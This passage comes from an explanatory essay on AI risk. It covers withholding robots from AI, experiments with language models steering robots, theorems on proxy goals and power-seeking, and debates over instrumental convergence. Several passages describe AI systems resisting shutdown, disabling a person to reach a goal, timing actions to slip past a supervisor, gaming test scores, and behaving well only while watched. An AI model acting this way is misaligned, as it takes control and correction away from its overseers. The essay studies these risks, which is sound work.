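Cotra replied that robots might learn these jobs because automating them is profitable, or that an AI might be intelligent enough to work them out by trial and error. She also thought an AI might skip conventional robots and design tiny machines based on biology. Lee didn't rule that out, but he thought it could take decades.

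Their estimates of how many people AI needs matter more for this decision than their dates. Cotra guessed that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems, and wanted somebody to work out the real figure and track it. If the number fell to a few thousand, an AI would no longer need the cooperation of society as a whole, only that of a small group of people who volunteered or were coerced. Lee doubted that a few thousand would ever be enough while robots still had gaps in their abilities, because there are so many scattered jobs.

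He did accept that an AI with too few robots could direct people who wore cameras and earpieces and followed its instructions exactly. He thought this would be possible a decade or more before robots could replace those people, though he hoped nobody would tolerate it. But people tolerate a lot for decent pay, and an Amazon warehouse already works a little like this.

Limiting robots could therefore make us safer even if it never blocked a particular attack. It would keep AI dependent on many people, and a conspiracy that needs ten million members is very hard to hide. But the limit would have to apply to robots in general, because a hospital that refuses to give its own AI a robot doesn't limit the robots that other companies are installing in power stations.

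People are already trying to automate some of the jobs that Lee listed. Microsoft Research is developing data-centre robots that handle cables and clean and install optical fibres. According to *New breed of humanoid robots trained to maintain China's power grid*, a dozen robots in a laboratory in southern China are copying young engineers to learn how to open control boxes and check for electrical leaks. The utility that runs the laboratory supplies 272 million people. Both projects aim to reduce the number of people needed for this work, but neither shows that machines can maintain a data centre or a grid without humans.

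### How well language models control robots

Robots are common in 2026, but most don't decide much for themselves. Amazon has installed more than a million robotic units, most with limited autonomy, according to Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works*. Most industrial robots stay in one place and repeat a task such as welding. Experiments in which language models control robots are better evidence of what a general-purpose AI could do with a body.

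In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could run a small wheeled household robot well enough to pass the butter, a job they split into five smaller tasks. DIGITIMES lists GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro among the six models. The researchers also had people steer the robot from a computer in exactly the same way as the models, as they explain in *LLM robots can't pass butter*. The best model scored 40 per cent, while the people averaged 95 per cent.

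That is close to the fair comparison the parity argument requires, because the people and the models did the same job with the same robot and controls. The people were much more capable, so if both had wanted to do harm with that robot, the people would have been more dangerous.

The models have improved since then. For Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), researchers randomly divided eight colleagues, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked them to program robot dogs to fetch beach balls. Only one team could use Claude. That team took about half as long as the other, and only that team made substantial progress towards a dog that could fetch a ball by itself.

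Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, then gave the job to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, with almost no human involvement. On the four tasks everyone had completed, the model took 9 minutes and 35 seconds (AI Beat, *Project Fetch Phase Two*, 2026), compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without it. The dog still failed to fetch the ball (Backlist, *Anthropic’s Project Fetch*, 2026). The human teams were beginners, so an experienced robotics engineer would presumably have taken less than 181 minutes.

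Controlling a robot takes more than writing control programs quickly. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on a wider range of bodies, mostly in simulation. The models controlled each body in different ways, sometimes setting the force of every motor themselves and sometimes giving general instructions to a separate program that could already make the body walk or grasp.

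When the models had to control the details of a robot's movements, they mostly failed. None of them got a humanoid robot up off the floor. In kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove, the best model succeeded with a robot arm 5.5 per cent of the time, and many models never succeeded. They were also far too slow. Keeping a legged robot balanced takes about 83 commands a second, and the models issued fewer than one every two seconds. A real robot would have fallen over between commands, so the researchers paused the simulation while each model produced the next one.

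Small aids greatly improved the models' performance. The researchers gave the models a cursor they could place on an image to find out what was there and how far away it was. On a set of ten kitchen tasks, this raised the success rate of the strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, from 6 to 32 per cent. Models also did much better when they could supervise a program trained to move the arm. Their interference made that program worse at familiar tasks, but the strongest models helped it with new tasks it couldn't do alone.

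The cursor gave the model a new affordance without changing its capability. So a developer who tests a model alone, finds that it can't move an arm and decides that an arm would be harmless may be badly wrong once somebody adds a good control program. Berman and colleagues conclude much the same. They also point out that a stationary arm is easier to control than a walking robot because it doesn't need to balance, and that laboratories and light manufacturing could plausibly already use one controlled by a language model. Stronger models have come out since these tests, so the success rates are probably higher now.

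The results were less impressive when the researchers asked each model to walk a real robot dog once around the office corridors. Every model failed. One classed a small rubbish bin as safely out of the way and walked the dog into it. The dog's leg got caught, and it dragged the bin for a couple of metres. Another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, detected its target's reflection in a glass door and sent the dog charging at the door, and the researchers had to stop it.

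The routes calculation leaves out accidents like these. If an AI has harmless aims but is clumsy, withholding the robot removes the whole danger, because the AI has no reason to get someone else to cause the accident. This is a good reason to keep today's models away from heavy machinery near people, regardless of how alien they are.

### What it costs to withhold them

Alt and colleagues hope that robots will make houses, medicines and food much cheaper, take over dangerous jobs, and help old and disabled people live more independently. A complete ban would give all this up, and it could also lead to deaths. Butler acknowledges that today's self-driving cars may look safer than human drivers. If they really are safer, more people will die on the roads every year if they are banned to guard against an AI that might never turn hostile.

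One of Lee's readers objected that Lee was playing down the danger of AI while proposing an extremely expensive precaution. The reader compared this to burning a bed in case there was a monster underneath, and thought it would be cheaper to give AI the right goals. It would be cheaper, but nobody knows how to do it reliably. Until someone does, the proper comparison is between restricting machines and trusting goals that developers can't guarantee.

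Companies might lose little at present from a narrower restriction that barred AI from controlling humanoid robots. Lee says that for most factory tasks a simple robot can already do 90 per cent of the work, and a person can carry over the box of parts. Epoch AI mentions a similar view, that factories have already divided their work between specialised machines and people who think, leaving few jobs that need a more dexterous robot. But Cotra expects general-purpose robots to become far more useful within ten years. If she is right, companies will lose much more from the restriction, and press hardest for exceptions, at about the time it starts to matter.

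Inspectors also have to be able to enforce any such rule. One reader of Lee's article proposed banning robots dexterous enough to do the physical jobs that only people can do now, so that computers would still depend on us. Another thought it would be enough to require an on-site operator, who could control up to ten robots, and ban control over the internet. The first reader answered that an inspector can't easily tell whether a robot has a wireless connection but can see whether it has human-level dexterity. That seems right, and it resembles the Oxford preference for crude barriers. But a ban on dexterity would also outlaw many useful robots that aren't connected to any network.

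Giving an AI machines has drawbacks of its own, some of which appear only later. Defenders of the claim point out that a technician can unplug one robot arm, but Alt and colleagues note that if a company has put robots into thousands of warehouses, hospitals and homes, shutting them down may mean sending somebody to each one. The company could stop them remotely through a permanent connection to every robot, but a hacker could use the same connection. A robot with good hands might also be able to remove its own safety mechanisms.

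People may also find it hard to go back to doing a job themselves once machines have done it for years, because the former workers forget how and builders redesign the workplace around the machines. A hospital can easily end a trial of a pharmacy robot this year, but after ten years of using the robot it may have no staff who know where the medicines are kept.

The owner of the machines may be a bigger problem than the AI. A coup normally needs the support, or at least the obedience, of thousands of soldiers, and Alt and colleagues worry that with military robots it would need only a few people at the top. A general with ordinary human ambitions and ten thousand obedient robots would be dangerous even if the AI had no alien motivations, and withholding manipulators from the AI would protect us from that general.

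### Limits already in force

Many factories already fence off their robots. Alt and colleagues explain that current standards aim to prevent forceful collisions, so most robots that have to touch things work behind safety fences or similar equipment. A fence is the sort of crude barrier the Oxford researchers wanted, and it restrains a robot's arm no matter what is controlling it. Companies would like to remove the fences because robots that work alongside people are more useful.

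The European Union's AI Act treats most advanced uses of physical AI as high-risk, so companies will have to monitor them and keep people in charge of them. Alt and colleagues say nobody has good technical ways to do this yet. Companies have some time to find them, because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

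Nuclear weapons are the clearest case for keeping an AI away from the controls. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that human beings, and not AI, should control the decision to use them. No inspections back up that statement, but both governments have strong reasons to keep the decision for themselves. A person then has to take the last step, and that person is more like the chemist than the courier, because nobody launches a nuclear missile without knowing what it is. An AI could still mislead the people who decide, for example by reporting a nonexistent attack, so the information they receive matters as well as who controls the launch.

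### Deciding for a particular system

The hospital is thinking of letting its AI control a robot that takes boxes off the pharmacy shelves. The worst command would probably injure a technician's hand or send the wrong drug to a ward. An AI that wanted to send the wrong drug could do so without the robot by printing a label, and a technician in a hurry would fetch the box. So withholding the robot does little to stop a determined AI, though it prevents some accidents.

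The hospital could get most of the benefit of withholding the robot while still using it. It could bolt the robot to a rail behind a fence and keep the morphine in a separate cupboard that opens only with a metal key. Someone would then have to unlock the cupboard in person, and that should be a pharmacist who will ask why the ward needs so much morphine.

The hospital should be much more reluctant to also let the AI run an automated laboratory that mixes drugs to order, because the worst command could poison every patient who received a dose. A pharmacist mixing the same drugs by hand might notice that something was wrong, and automating the work would remove that safeguard. The hospital could instead let the AI propose each recipe and have a pharmacist check it against the patient's needs before starting the machine herself.

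## Judge the goals again as agency grows

People rarely keep the limits they first set for an AI. If the AI that orders supplies for the hospital pharmacy works well for a year, the hospital will probably raise its $500 spending limit, install a more capable model and stop checking every order. The AI's goal is still to keep the shelves full, so nobody sees a reason to inspect that goal again.

Stuart Armstrong's *AI risk*, a summary on LessWrong, explains why a goal that is harmless in a weak AI can be dangerous in a powerful one. His example is a spam filter meant to reduce the number of spam messages people receive. A weak filter can only move messages into a folder. A very powerful one could have all the spammers killed, shut down the internet or kill everybody, and any of these would reduce spam more thoroughly. Similarly, an AI meant to make people report more happiness in surveys could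 publicly execute anyone who reported being unhappy.

Armstrong adds that the AI might know that nobody meant this, but would do it anyway if its only goal were to reduce spam. Today's language models may also care about avoiding harm, so the example doesn't show how likely such behaviour is. But the weak filter never had a chance to kill a spammer, so its clean record is no evidence of what it would do if it could.

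### What an incomplete goal does to everything else

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when a proxy goal leads to disaster. It describes the world by L numbers, one for each thing people care about, and assumes that people always prefer more of each. Resources are scarce, so past a certain point nobody can raise one number without lowering another. Each number also has a minimum. Somebody gives a robot a goal that depends on only J of these numbers (J < L), and the robot keeps changing the world until its score is as high as possible.

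If the world settles into a final state, everything the goal leaves out ends up at its minimum. If something omitted were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on something the goal mentions, and raise its score, so the state would not be final.

That needn't be a disaster, because the floor might be comfortable. The main theorem has a further condition, which concerns the states of the world that are possible with the available resources and at least as good as some chosen level. The set of these states must be compact, which here means that it includes its edges and is bounded in every direction. Roughly, if the robot pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result either requires more resources than are available or is worse than the chosen level.

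Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that when this condition holds for every level, no incomplete goal is safe forever. The robot will eventually bring the world down to any level of value we name, provided that something the goal omits can fall low enough. They also proved that if the condition fails, a robot can pursue some incomplete goal without this happening. The result doesn't depend on how the robot searches for improvements. The usual reason the condition holds is diminishing returns, where each further gain in one thing is worth less than the last.

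To see the effect, suppose we give the hospital's AI the bigger job of dividing 100 units of money between medicines, equipment, nursing and cleaning. The true value to patients is the sum of the natural logarithms of the four amounts. A logarithm rises quickly at first and then slowly, like the benefit of adding nurses to a ward. The AI's reward is the sum of the logarithms for medicines and equipment only, because those appear in the stock records.

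| Units moved from each of nursing and cleaning | Medicines and equipment, each | Nursing and cleaning, each | AI's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 | 6.44 | 12.88 |
| 5 | 30 | 20 | 6.80 | 12.79 |
| 20 | 45 | 5 | 7.61 | 10.83 |
| 24.9 | 49.9 | 0.1 | 7.82 | 3.21 |

Moving 5 units from nursing and 5 from cleaning does so little harm that an inspector would probably miss it. Most of the harm comes at the end. Between the last two rows, the AI raises its own score by only 0.21, while the true value falls by 7.6.

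An inspector might see an improvement at first. Suppose the hospital started with 40 units each for nursing and cleaning and only 10 each for medicines and equipment, which gives a true value of 11.98. If the AI could move only 15 units from each of the budgets its goal neglects, nursing and cleaning, it would bring all four budgets to 25 and raise the true value to 12.88, the highest possible. The hospital might reward the AI with control of the whole budget, and the AI would then keep moving money in the same direction, lowering the true value towards 3.21. Even a careful inspector could miss this danger, because the goal really did help patients while the AI's power was limited.

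In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example, a website that recommends posts and videos, the designers reward two of the four things they care about. The true value again rises for a while before it falls, whichever two they choose.

A human manager with the same bonus, the same authority and no other concerns would produce the same figures as the AI. A real manager would probably stop long before the cleaning budget reached 0.1, because she has to walk through the wards, which gives her a goal that the AI lacks. The outcome depends on what the goal leaves out and how hard the agent pursues it.

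So far this supports both the parity argument and limiting an AI's means. An AI that can move only 5 units from each budget can do only 0.08 of harm from an even split. But this protection comes entirely from the limit, so the hospital has to judge the goal again whenever it raises the limit, installs a more capable model or leaves the AI unsupervised for longer.

### How far the theorem applies

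The philosopher Sven Neth accepts the general worry in *Against Proxy Optimization* but thinks the theorem describes it badly. The theorem shows only that an incomplete goal would do great damage if the floors were low, and they may not be. If a law required the hospital to spend at least 20 units each on nursing and cleaning, the AI would stop at 12.79, however powerful it was.

Neth also objects that the compactness condition excludes any measure of value with a lowest possible level. A proxy goal can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

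He proposes a condition that is easier to check. The goal must omit something that is now above its floor, and every possible state in which that thing is at its floor must be worse than the present. An agent that fully optimises the proxy will then leave things worse than it found them. Suppose the hospital's floor for cleaning is 0.1. Even with the rest of the money shared perfectly among the other three budgets, the value would be only 8.2, compared with 12.88 for the even split, so the condition holds. People can apply it without logarithms by asking whether patients would be worse off than today if the hospital practically stopped cleaning, whatever it bought with the savings.

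Like the original theorem, Neth's result concerns the end of the process and doesn't establish how soon the trouble starts. Somebody might replace a slow AI before it reaches that point, but more capable systems may reach it sooner.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. One is to make the AI leave everything its goal omits unchanged, which is hard when nobody can list all those things. The other is to keep updating the goal. When the hospital had 10 units of medicine and 40 of nursing, another unit of medicine was worth about four times as much as another unit of nursing, so it made sense to reward the AI for medicine. Once both reach 25, they are worth the same, and the hospital should reward something else or stop. Updating the goal works only if the AI changes the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't interfere when they want to change its goal.

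Neth points out that it also requires the hospital to measure the value of everything, and people use proxies because they can't do that. He suggests a cruder version in which we only need to notice whether things are getting better or worse overall. We let the AI pursue the proxy, stop it when things get worse, and look for a better proxy. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists other research on limiting how hard a system optimises a goal that may be wrong. Neth admits that stopping an AI assumes it will let itself be switched off.

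### Whether human values would fail too

In "An even deeper atheism", Carlsmith asks whether human values would pass the test that pessimists expect AI values to fail. Pessimists argue that two sets of values can agree about every familiar choice and still disagree about the best possible world. A very powerful agent searches through far more possibilities than we ever consider and picks the one that scores highest by its own values, and the two sets of values may no longer agree about that choice.

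This argument applies to humans as well as machines. Carlsmith compares two kinds of utilitarian, one who wants as much happiness as possible and one who cares only about preventing suffering. They have the same kind of brain, think in similar ways and may write for the same blogs. But if each could rearrange the universe, the first would fill it with bliss, while the second would empty it so that nothing could suffer.

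Carlsmith also borrows a comparison from the blogger Scott Alexander. Several train lines in the San Francisco area share a track for part of the way, so it doesn't matter which one a passenger takes until the lines separate. Ordinary moral questions are like the shared track, because everyone agrees that people should give to charity and shouldn't steal from the poor.

Some of Carlsmith's friends endorse values that would allow a future in which one perfect experience repeats forever, which is Yudkowsky's example of a worthless future. They might change their minds if they thought about it for long enough, and perhaps all humans would end up agreeing, but Carlsmith calls that a convenient hypothesis that nobody has defended. Without that hypothesis, someone who takes the argument seriously ends up trusting nobody else with great power. They can't even trust themselves next week, since reading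 a book in the meantime might slightly change what they want.

Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He thinks plenty of humans would make a far better future than one full of paper clips. If he is right, small differences in values aren't always fatal, and some differences between an AI's values and ours may not be fatal either. Someone who thinks small differences are always fatal should also be terrified of a human with the same power, so on either view, knowing that an agent is human isn't enough to tell us whether it is dangerous.

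Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, offers a more hopeful view. Human values already cover a region rather than a single point, so an AI whose values fell within that region would be no worse than some other person controlling the future. She also thinks the usual examples involve the wrong kind of mistake. They leave out a whole value, such as the dislike of repetition, as a person might when writing down human values from memory. A face drawn without a nose is unconvincing, but image generators trained on photographs hardly ever leave out the nose.

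The hospital example supports her. Suppose the AI values all four budgets but gives medicines and equipment 20 per cent too much weight and nursing and cleaning 20 per cent too little. An agent that maximises a weighted sum of logarithms divides the money in proportion to the weights, so it spends 30, 30, 20 and 20. The true value of this split is 12.79. The AI will keep this split however much power it gains, because moving any more money would lower its own score.

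But the AI that cares only about medicines and equipment passes through the same budget of 30, 30, 20 and 20 on its way to 3.21. An inspector who sees that budget can't tell which AI produced it. To find out, she has to see what the AI does, or would do, when it can move more of the budget.

If a proxy never differs from the true value by more than some amount, then maximising the proxy loses at most twice that amount. But this guarantee requires the difference to stay within that limit even in the strange situations that only a powerful system could bring about. Grace also allows that training might accidentally produce an AI that only pretends to have the values its developers wanted, in which case its real values could be almost anything.

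### Why many goals lead to the same steps

Incomplete goals would matter less if people could always correct them. But in a 2008 paper on the "basic AI drives", quoted in *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that, unless its designers took special care, even a robot built to play chess would try to avoid being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would do these things because they would help it win at chess, even though nobody had programmed it to do them. Omohundro also expected such systems to improve themselves and protect their goals from change, and described these drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

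Bostrom later drew up a similar list, which also included better technology, and stated the general thesis of instrumental convergence.

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article, neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued that this fear comes from confusing intelligence with a drive to dominate. People associate the two, they wrote, because cleverness helped our primate ancestors gain status. They argued that animals evolved a survival instinct, but AI systems didn't evolve and so don't need one. Even among animals, intelligence is only weakly linked to dominance. Orangutans are highly intelligent but mostly live alone, and female Asian elephants cooperate closely without clear hierarchies. Zador and LeCun thought dominance had more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

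They may be right about instincts, but Omohundro's chess robot didn't need any. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces an online discussion in which Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied by imagining a robot that gets a reward only for fetching coffee. There is a small chance that a person will switch it off on the way, but the robot can press a button to disable the person first. Pressing the button is then part of the best plan for getting the coffee, even if the robot doesn't hate anyone or enjoy power.

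*Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same reply more generally. A robot crossing a road to fetch coffee has to avoid the trucks, because a crushed robot can't bring the coffee. Animals stay alive by using a survival instinct, but a machine might protect itself without one. The danger comes from the self-protection, whatever the reason for it.

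LeCun answered that the robot's reason to survive disappears once it has delivered the coffee. He also thought that anyone able to build a superintelligent machine would know better than to give it an open-ended goal without safeguards, just as nobody builds cars without brakes. He said people could add missing safeguards later, much as societies pass new laws. If that failed, they could attack the machine physically or build another designed only to defeat it.

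Zador added that killing people is a poor plan for a robot if they can retaliate. He argued that a robot powerful enough to withstand retaliation could put a force field around its off switch and leave everyone alive. Russell replied that a robot nobody could switch off was one of the things he was trying to avoid.

LeCun's point about coffee is a good one, and it suggests checking how long an AI's task lasts. A robot that fetches one coffee has a reason to survive for ten minutes, while an AI that has to keep a pharmacy stocked for ten years has a reason to survive that long, even if it follows the same instruction each morning. Longer tasks therefore call for another inspection of the AI's goals, just as bigger budgets do.

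The point about stupidity is weaker, partly because of LeCun's own example. He mentioned that Facebook had stopped trying to maximise clicks several years earlier and had since dropped time spent in the app as a target. Russell used this to argue that intelligent people had put the wrong goal into a system that reached billions of users and had found out only afterwards. But the company did change the goal, as LeCun had said it could. Facebook's software could not resist the change, so the episode shows how easily people can give a system a bad goal, but we can learn little from it about removing one from a system that resists.

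Yoshua Bengio, trying to mediate, thought the disagreement was mainly about whether people could handle the gap between a machine's goals and their own. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of success and that Russell was not.

### What the theorems prove

Alexander Turner, who blogs as TurnTrout, found the debate confused. He thought the participants should have been arguing about how likely it is that seeking power is an AI's best plan, or that training will produce an AI that seeks power, given what we believe about the AI's surroundings and likely goals.

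In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to state the question mathematically. They used Markov decision processes, which resemble board games. The agent chooses a move on each square, and fixed rules set the odds of where it lands next. Each square gives a certain reward. An optimal policy is a set of choices that collects as much reward as possible.

Suppose an agent can turn left, where it shuts down for good, or right, into a hall with three doors, each leading to a room where it will stay forever. There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these four endings. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so turning right is best in the other 18. Most of these goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown, even though we never gave it the goal of surviving.

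Turner and colleagues proved a general version. Suppose one choice leads to a region that contains a copy of everything available in another region. Then, for at least half of the ways of shuffling any set of rewards, going to the region with more options is at least as good as going to the other. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Tadepalli, raised that half to three-quarters for a toy example. It also suggests that perhaps only one goal in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

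The theorem is about agents that always make the best possible choice. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), defends this as a reasonable way to represent very high intelligence. That may be right, but the language model in the pharmacy doesn't always make the best possible choice. Turner's work with Tadepalli extends the result to many agents that choose less well, provided somebody could redirect them towards different goals.

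A bigger problem is that developers don't choose goals by shuffling rewards. Most possible strings of letters are gibberish, but we don't expect gibberish when we open a novel. If training reliably put the 4 on the shutdown, our agent would turn left every time, and the other 18 cases wouldn't matter. Unless an AI's goal is something like a random draw, we can't use the share of possible goals that favour power to estimate how likely that AI is to seek power.

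*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains that the comparison also assumes each choice takes the agent somewhere it couldn't otherwise reach. This assumption fits a permanent shutdown but fits less well when the hospital turns its AI off every night and on again in the morning, because the AI then loses few options by accepting the shutdown.

In power-seeking theorems, "power" means having more options. An agent can keep its options open without taking any from people, so even a proof that AIs prefer to have more options wouldn't show that they will overthrow anyone. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad argues that many recent theorems face five challenges, and he examines how much they can show about the risk to humanity.

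In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But he thinks the claim may not help us predict much, since we can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they give. For example, the pharmacy AI might have to choose between a larger budget and access to patients' records, and neither would let it do everything the other would.

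The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used a different method and got mixed results, according to Clark. He asked what an agent with randomly chosen desires would do, and found a bias towards keeping its desires unchanged and towards choices that leave more choices open later, but not towards survival. He thinks we shouldn't put the chance that such an agent acts to preserve itself above one half. Clark replies that a goal that takes time to achieve gives an agent a reason to keep running until then, whatever the average over random desires may be. That is true of the ten-year pharmacy task, but the reason may be too weak to change what the AI does.

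Clark's argument is about AIs with good goals. An AI that truly cared about patients would have no reason to kill anyone, but it could still have a reason to make sure nobody overruled it. For example, it might save its most controversial orders for when the sceptical pharmacist was on holiday. Nobody would get hurt, but the hospital would have lost control without noticing. Clark limits this to AIs that regard their goals as settled and see nothing to learn from being overruled. An AI that was unsure what its goal should be would have reason to welcome correction. So a second inspection should look at how the AI treats its supervisors, even if the first one found nothing wrong with its goal.

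Grace questions whether future systems will pursue goals so consistently. A thermostat pushes a room towards 68 degrees, but it doesn't seek resources to pay for better heating. Grace describes a range of systems between the thermostat and a perfect maximiser. A robot might keep a house tidy by following a huge number of rules, such as "if you are in the hall, go north", without ever looking for a new way to do it. It wouldn't become more single-minded either, because none of its rules would lead it to think about improving itself.

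She expects customers to want something in between. An AI that can work out its own strategy saves them effort, which is why companies build agents. But an AI that pursues its goal by shocking methods causes trouble for its owner long before it endangers humanity. Employers likewise often prefer people who follow the rules to people who promote the company's interests in unexpected ways.

This was a reasonable guess in 2022, and most AI systems still behave much as she describes. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 looked for new routes to a better test score and found one that their developers hadn't foreseen, which a robot built from fixed rules couldn't have done.

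### Whether stronger systems misbehave more

Experiments can show how the effects of a flawed goal change as the system pursuing it improves. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained AI systems of different strengths to pursue slightly wrong goals in four simulated environments.

In one simulation, an AI controlled a car joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded the AI for a high average speed. Small models let the car join, but larger ones stopped it on the slip road, which raised the average speed because the many cars already on the motorway could go faster. The change was abrupt, so testing only the small models would have given no warning.

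This resembles the hospital example, with the stranded driver in place of the neglected wards. Neth mentions a similar result from Gao and colleagues, who trained systems against a simplified model of what people would approve of. The true value rose for a while and then fell, much as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's calculations.

These systems had one explicit reward to maximise. Modern language models get their motives from human text and several kinds of training, so their failures may look different. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele and colleagues, 2026) asks whether capable models fail because they consistently pursue the wrong goal or because they do something different each time.

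Suppose that the pharmacy needs 100 boxes of gloves a week. One AI orders 120 every week, as if it wanted a stockpile. Another orders 80 and 120 in alternate weeks. Both are wrong by 20 boxes each time, but the second AI's average is exactly right, and its mistakes don't serve any goal. Statisticians split the average squared error into two parts,

error = bias² + variance,

where the bias is the distance of the average order from the right one and the variance measures how much the orders differ among themselves. The error is 400 for both AIs. For the stockpiler it is all bias, and for the other AI it is all variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share that comes from variance the model's incoherence, so the two AIs score 0 and 1.

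Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures became. The effect of model size varied by experiment, but in several settings larger, more capable models were more incoherent than smaller ones. The researchers therefore expect future failures to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

A model can have consistent preferences and still act on them incoherently. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more consistent preferences, but they asked for one simple choice at a time, whereas incoherence grew over long stretches of work.

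If Hägele and colleagues are right, the opposing view is somewhat weaker, because an AI that forgets what it is doing is unlikely to carry out a ten-year plot. Limits on its means would also work better, because an incoherent AI that lost its robot wouldn't hire a courier instead. But accidents can also kill people, and they get worse as an AI controls more.

Even if most failures are incoherent, goal-directed ones may not be rare. If only one failure in a hundred serves a goal, a company running a million copies may still see many of them. The agents in the Hugging Face incident kept pursuing their goal for six days. The evidence so far suggests that more capable systems can fail in both ways, so somebody inspecting a stronger model shouldn't assume that it is just a better version of the weak one.

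### Building systems with less agency

If goals become hazardous as agency grows, one answer is to build systems with very little agency. The Scientist AI that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 would have one part that produces theories to explain what it observes and another that uses them to answer questions. Both parts would include estimates of uncertainty in their output. A hospital could ask it how much morphine the wards will need next month, and a pharmacist would decide what to order. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using it as a guard against harmful actions by AI agents. It would estimate the chance that a proposed action would cause harm, and people could block the action if the chance was too high.

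At a summit in Delhi in 2026, Bengio was still arguing that AI systems should make predictions without any goal, because goals could give them dangerous drives, according to an account quoted in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), a personal blog. The blog argues that we should worry less about whether a system has goals than about how hard it optimises and how tightly people bound it. The hospital example partly supports this, since the AI with all four hospital budgets in its goal was safe at any strength, while the one with two was safe only while it was weak. But both of those AIs moved the money themselves, whereas a system that only forecasts could cause the outcomes at the dangerous end of the table only if somebody followed its advice.

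One objection to building AI without goals is that customers want the work done. Grace notes that a system without goals might do almost as much of the thinking, but a person would still have to look at the objective, decide what needs doing and ask for it. A company that automates this step too will save money, which gives its competitors a reason to do the same. Using the Scientist AI as a guard avoids some of this problem, because companies could keep their agents. But it would have to be fast enough to check everything an agent did, and good enough to recognise harmful actions the agent might be trying to disguise.

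A prediction can also change what it predicts. Suppose the AI forecasts heavy use of heparin, so the pharmacist stocks up, and doctors then prescribe it because there is plenty on the shelf. The forecast was accurate partly because the AI made it. If developers train the AI only on the accuracy of its forecasts, they may teach it to prefer self-fulfilling ones, and that preference would effectively be a goal. Developers can reduce this risk by training the AI on past records, which its answers can't affect.

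It is also easy to turn an AI that only predicts into part of a system that acts. A programmer can write a short program that queries the AI for the order that would best keep the shelves full, places that order, and repeats the process each day. Although the AI would still only be answering questions, the hospital would again have an agent with the goal of keeping the shelves full, and someone would need to inspect that goal as if it were new.

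## Combine goals and means into one assessment

Somebody who has judged an AI's goals and listed its means still has to decide how dangerous it is. Security analysts face the same problem with foreign armies. In 1958 the political scientist J. David Singer proposed that the threat one country sees in another is the other's estimated capability multiplied by its estimated intent. Belgium has little fear of the French army, which is much bigger than its own, because hardly anyone in Belgium thinks France intends to invade.

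For an AI, Singer's "capability" corresponds to its means of action. People who want to take away its tools hope to lower the capability term, and people who worry about alien goals hope to lower the intent term. If the rule is right, halving either term reduces the threat equally.

### What to multiply

Intent is awkward to ask about in an AI. The Anthropic models that broke into real companies in 2026 thought they were in a simulation, so they had no intent to harm those companies, and Singer's product would have been zero. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which more than 100 experts helped guide, treats loss of control over an AI as requiring propensity as well as capability. Propensity is how often a system does harm when it can, so it includes harm done by mistake.

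Propensity is also hard to measure. The same report warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. The problem is at least as serious for propensity, because a model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over.

Yoshua Bengio, who chaired that report, had tried a longer product in 2023. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, invited experts to estimate four probabilities, assuming that society and its regulations don't change in any relevant way:

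- P<sub>A</sub> is the chance that, within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI (one that outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks) at a price a midsize company can afford.
- P<sub>B</sub> is the chance that, if so, somebody will deliberately tell such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- P<sub>C</sub> is the chance that, if people can build such an AI, somebody will give it instructions that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example with a strong goal of preserving itself.
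- P<sub>D</sub> is the chance that existing defences will protect us even if people can build such an AI and somebody misuses or misdirects it in one of these ways.

The risk of catastrophe is then approximately

P<sub>A</sub> × [1 − (1 − P<sub>B</sub>)(1 − P<sub>C</sub>)] × (1 − P<sub>D</sub>).

The term in square brackets is the probability that somebody gives the AI a catastrophic order or a dangerous goal. If the four probabilities were, to invent some numbers, 50, 20, 30 and 90 per cent, this term would be 0.44 and the risk would be 0.5 × 0.44 × 0.1, or 2.2 per cent.

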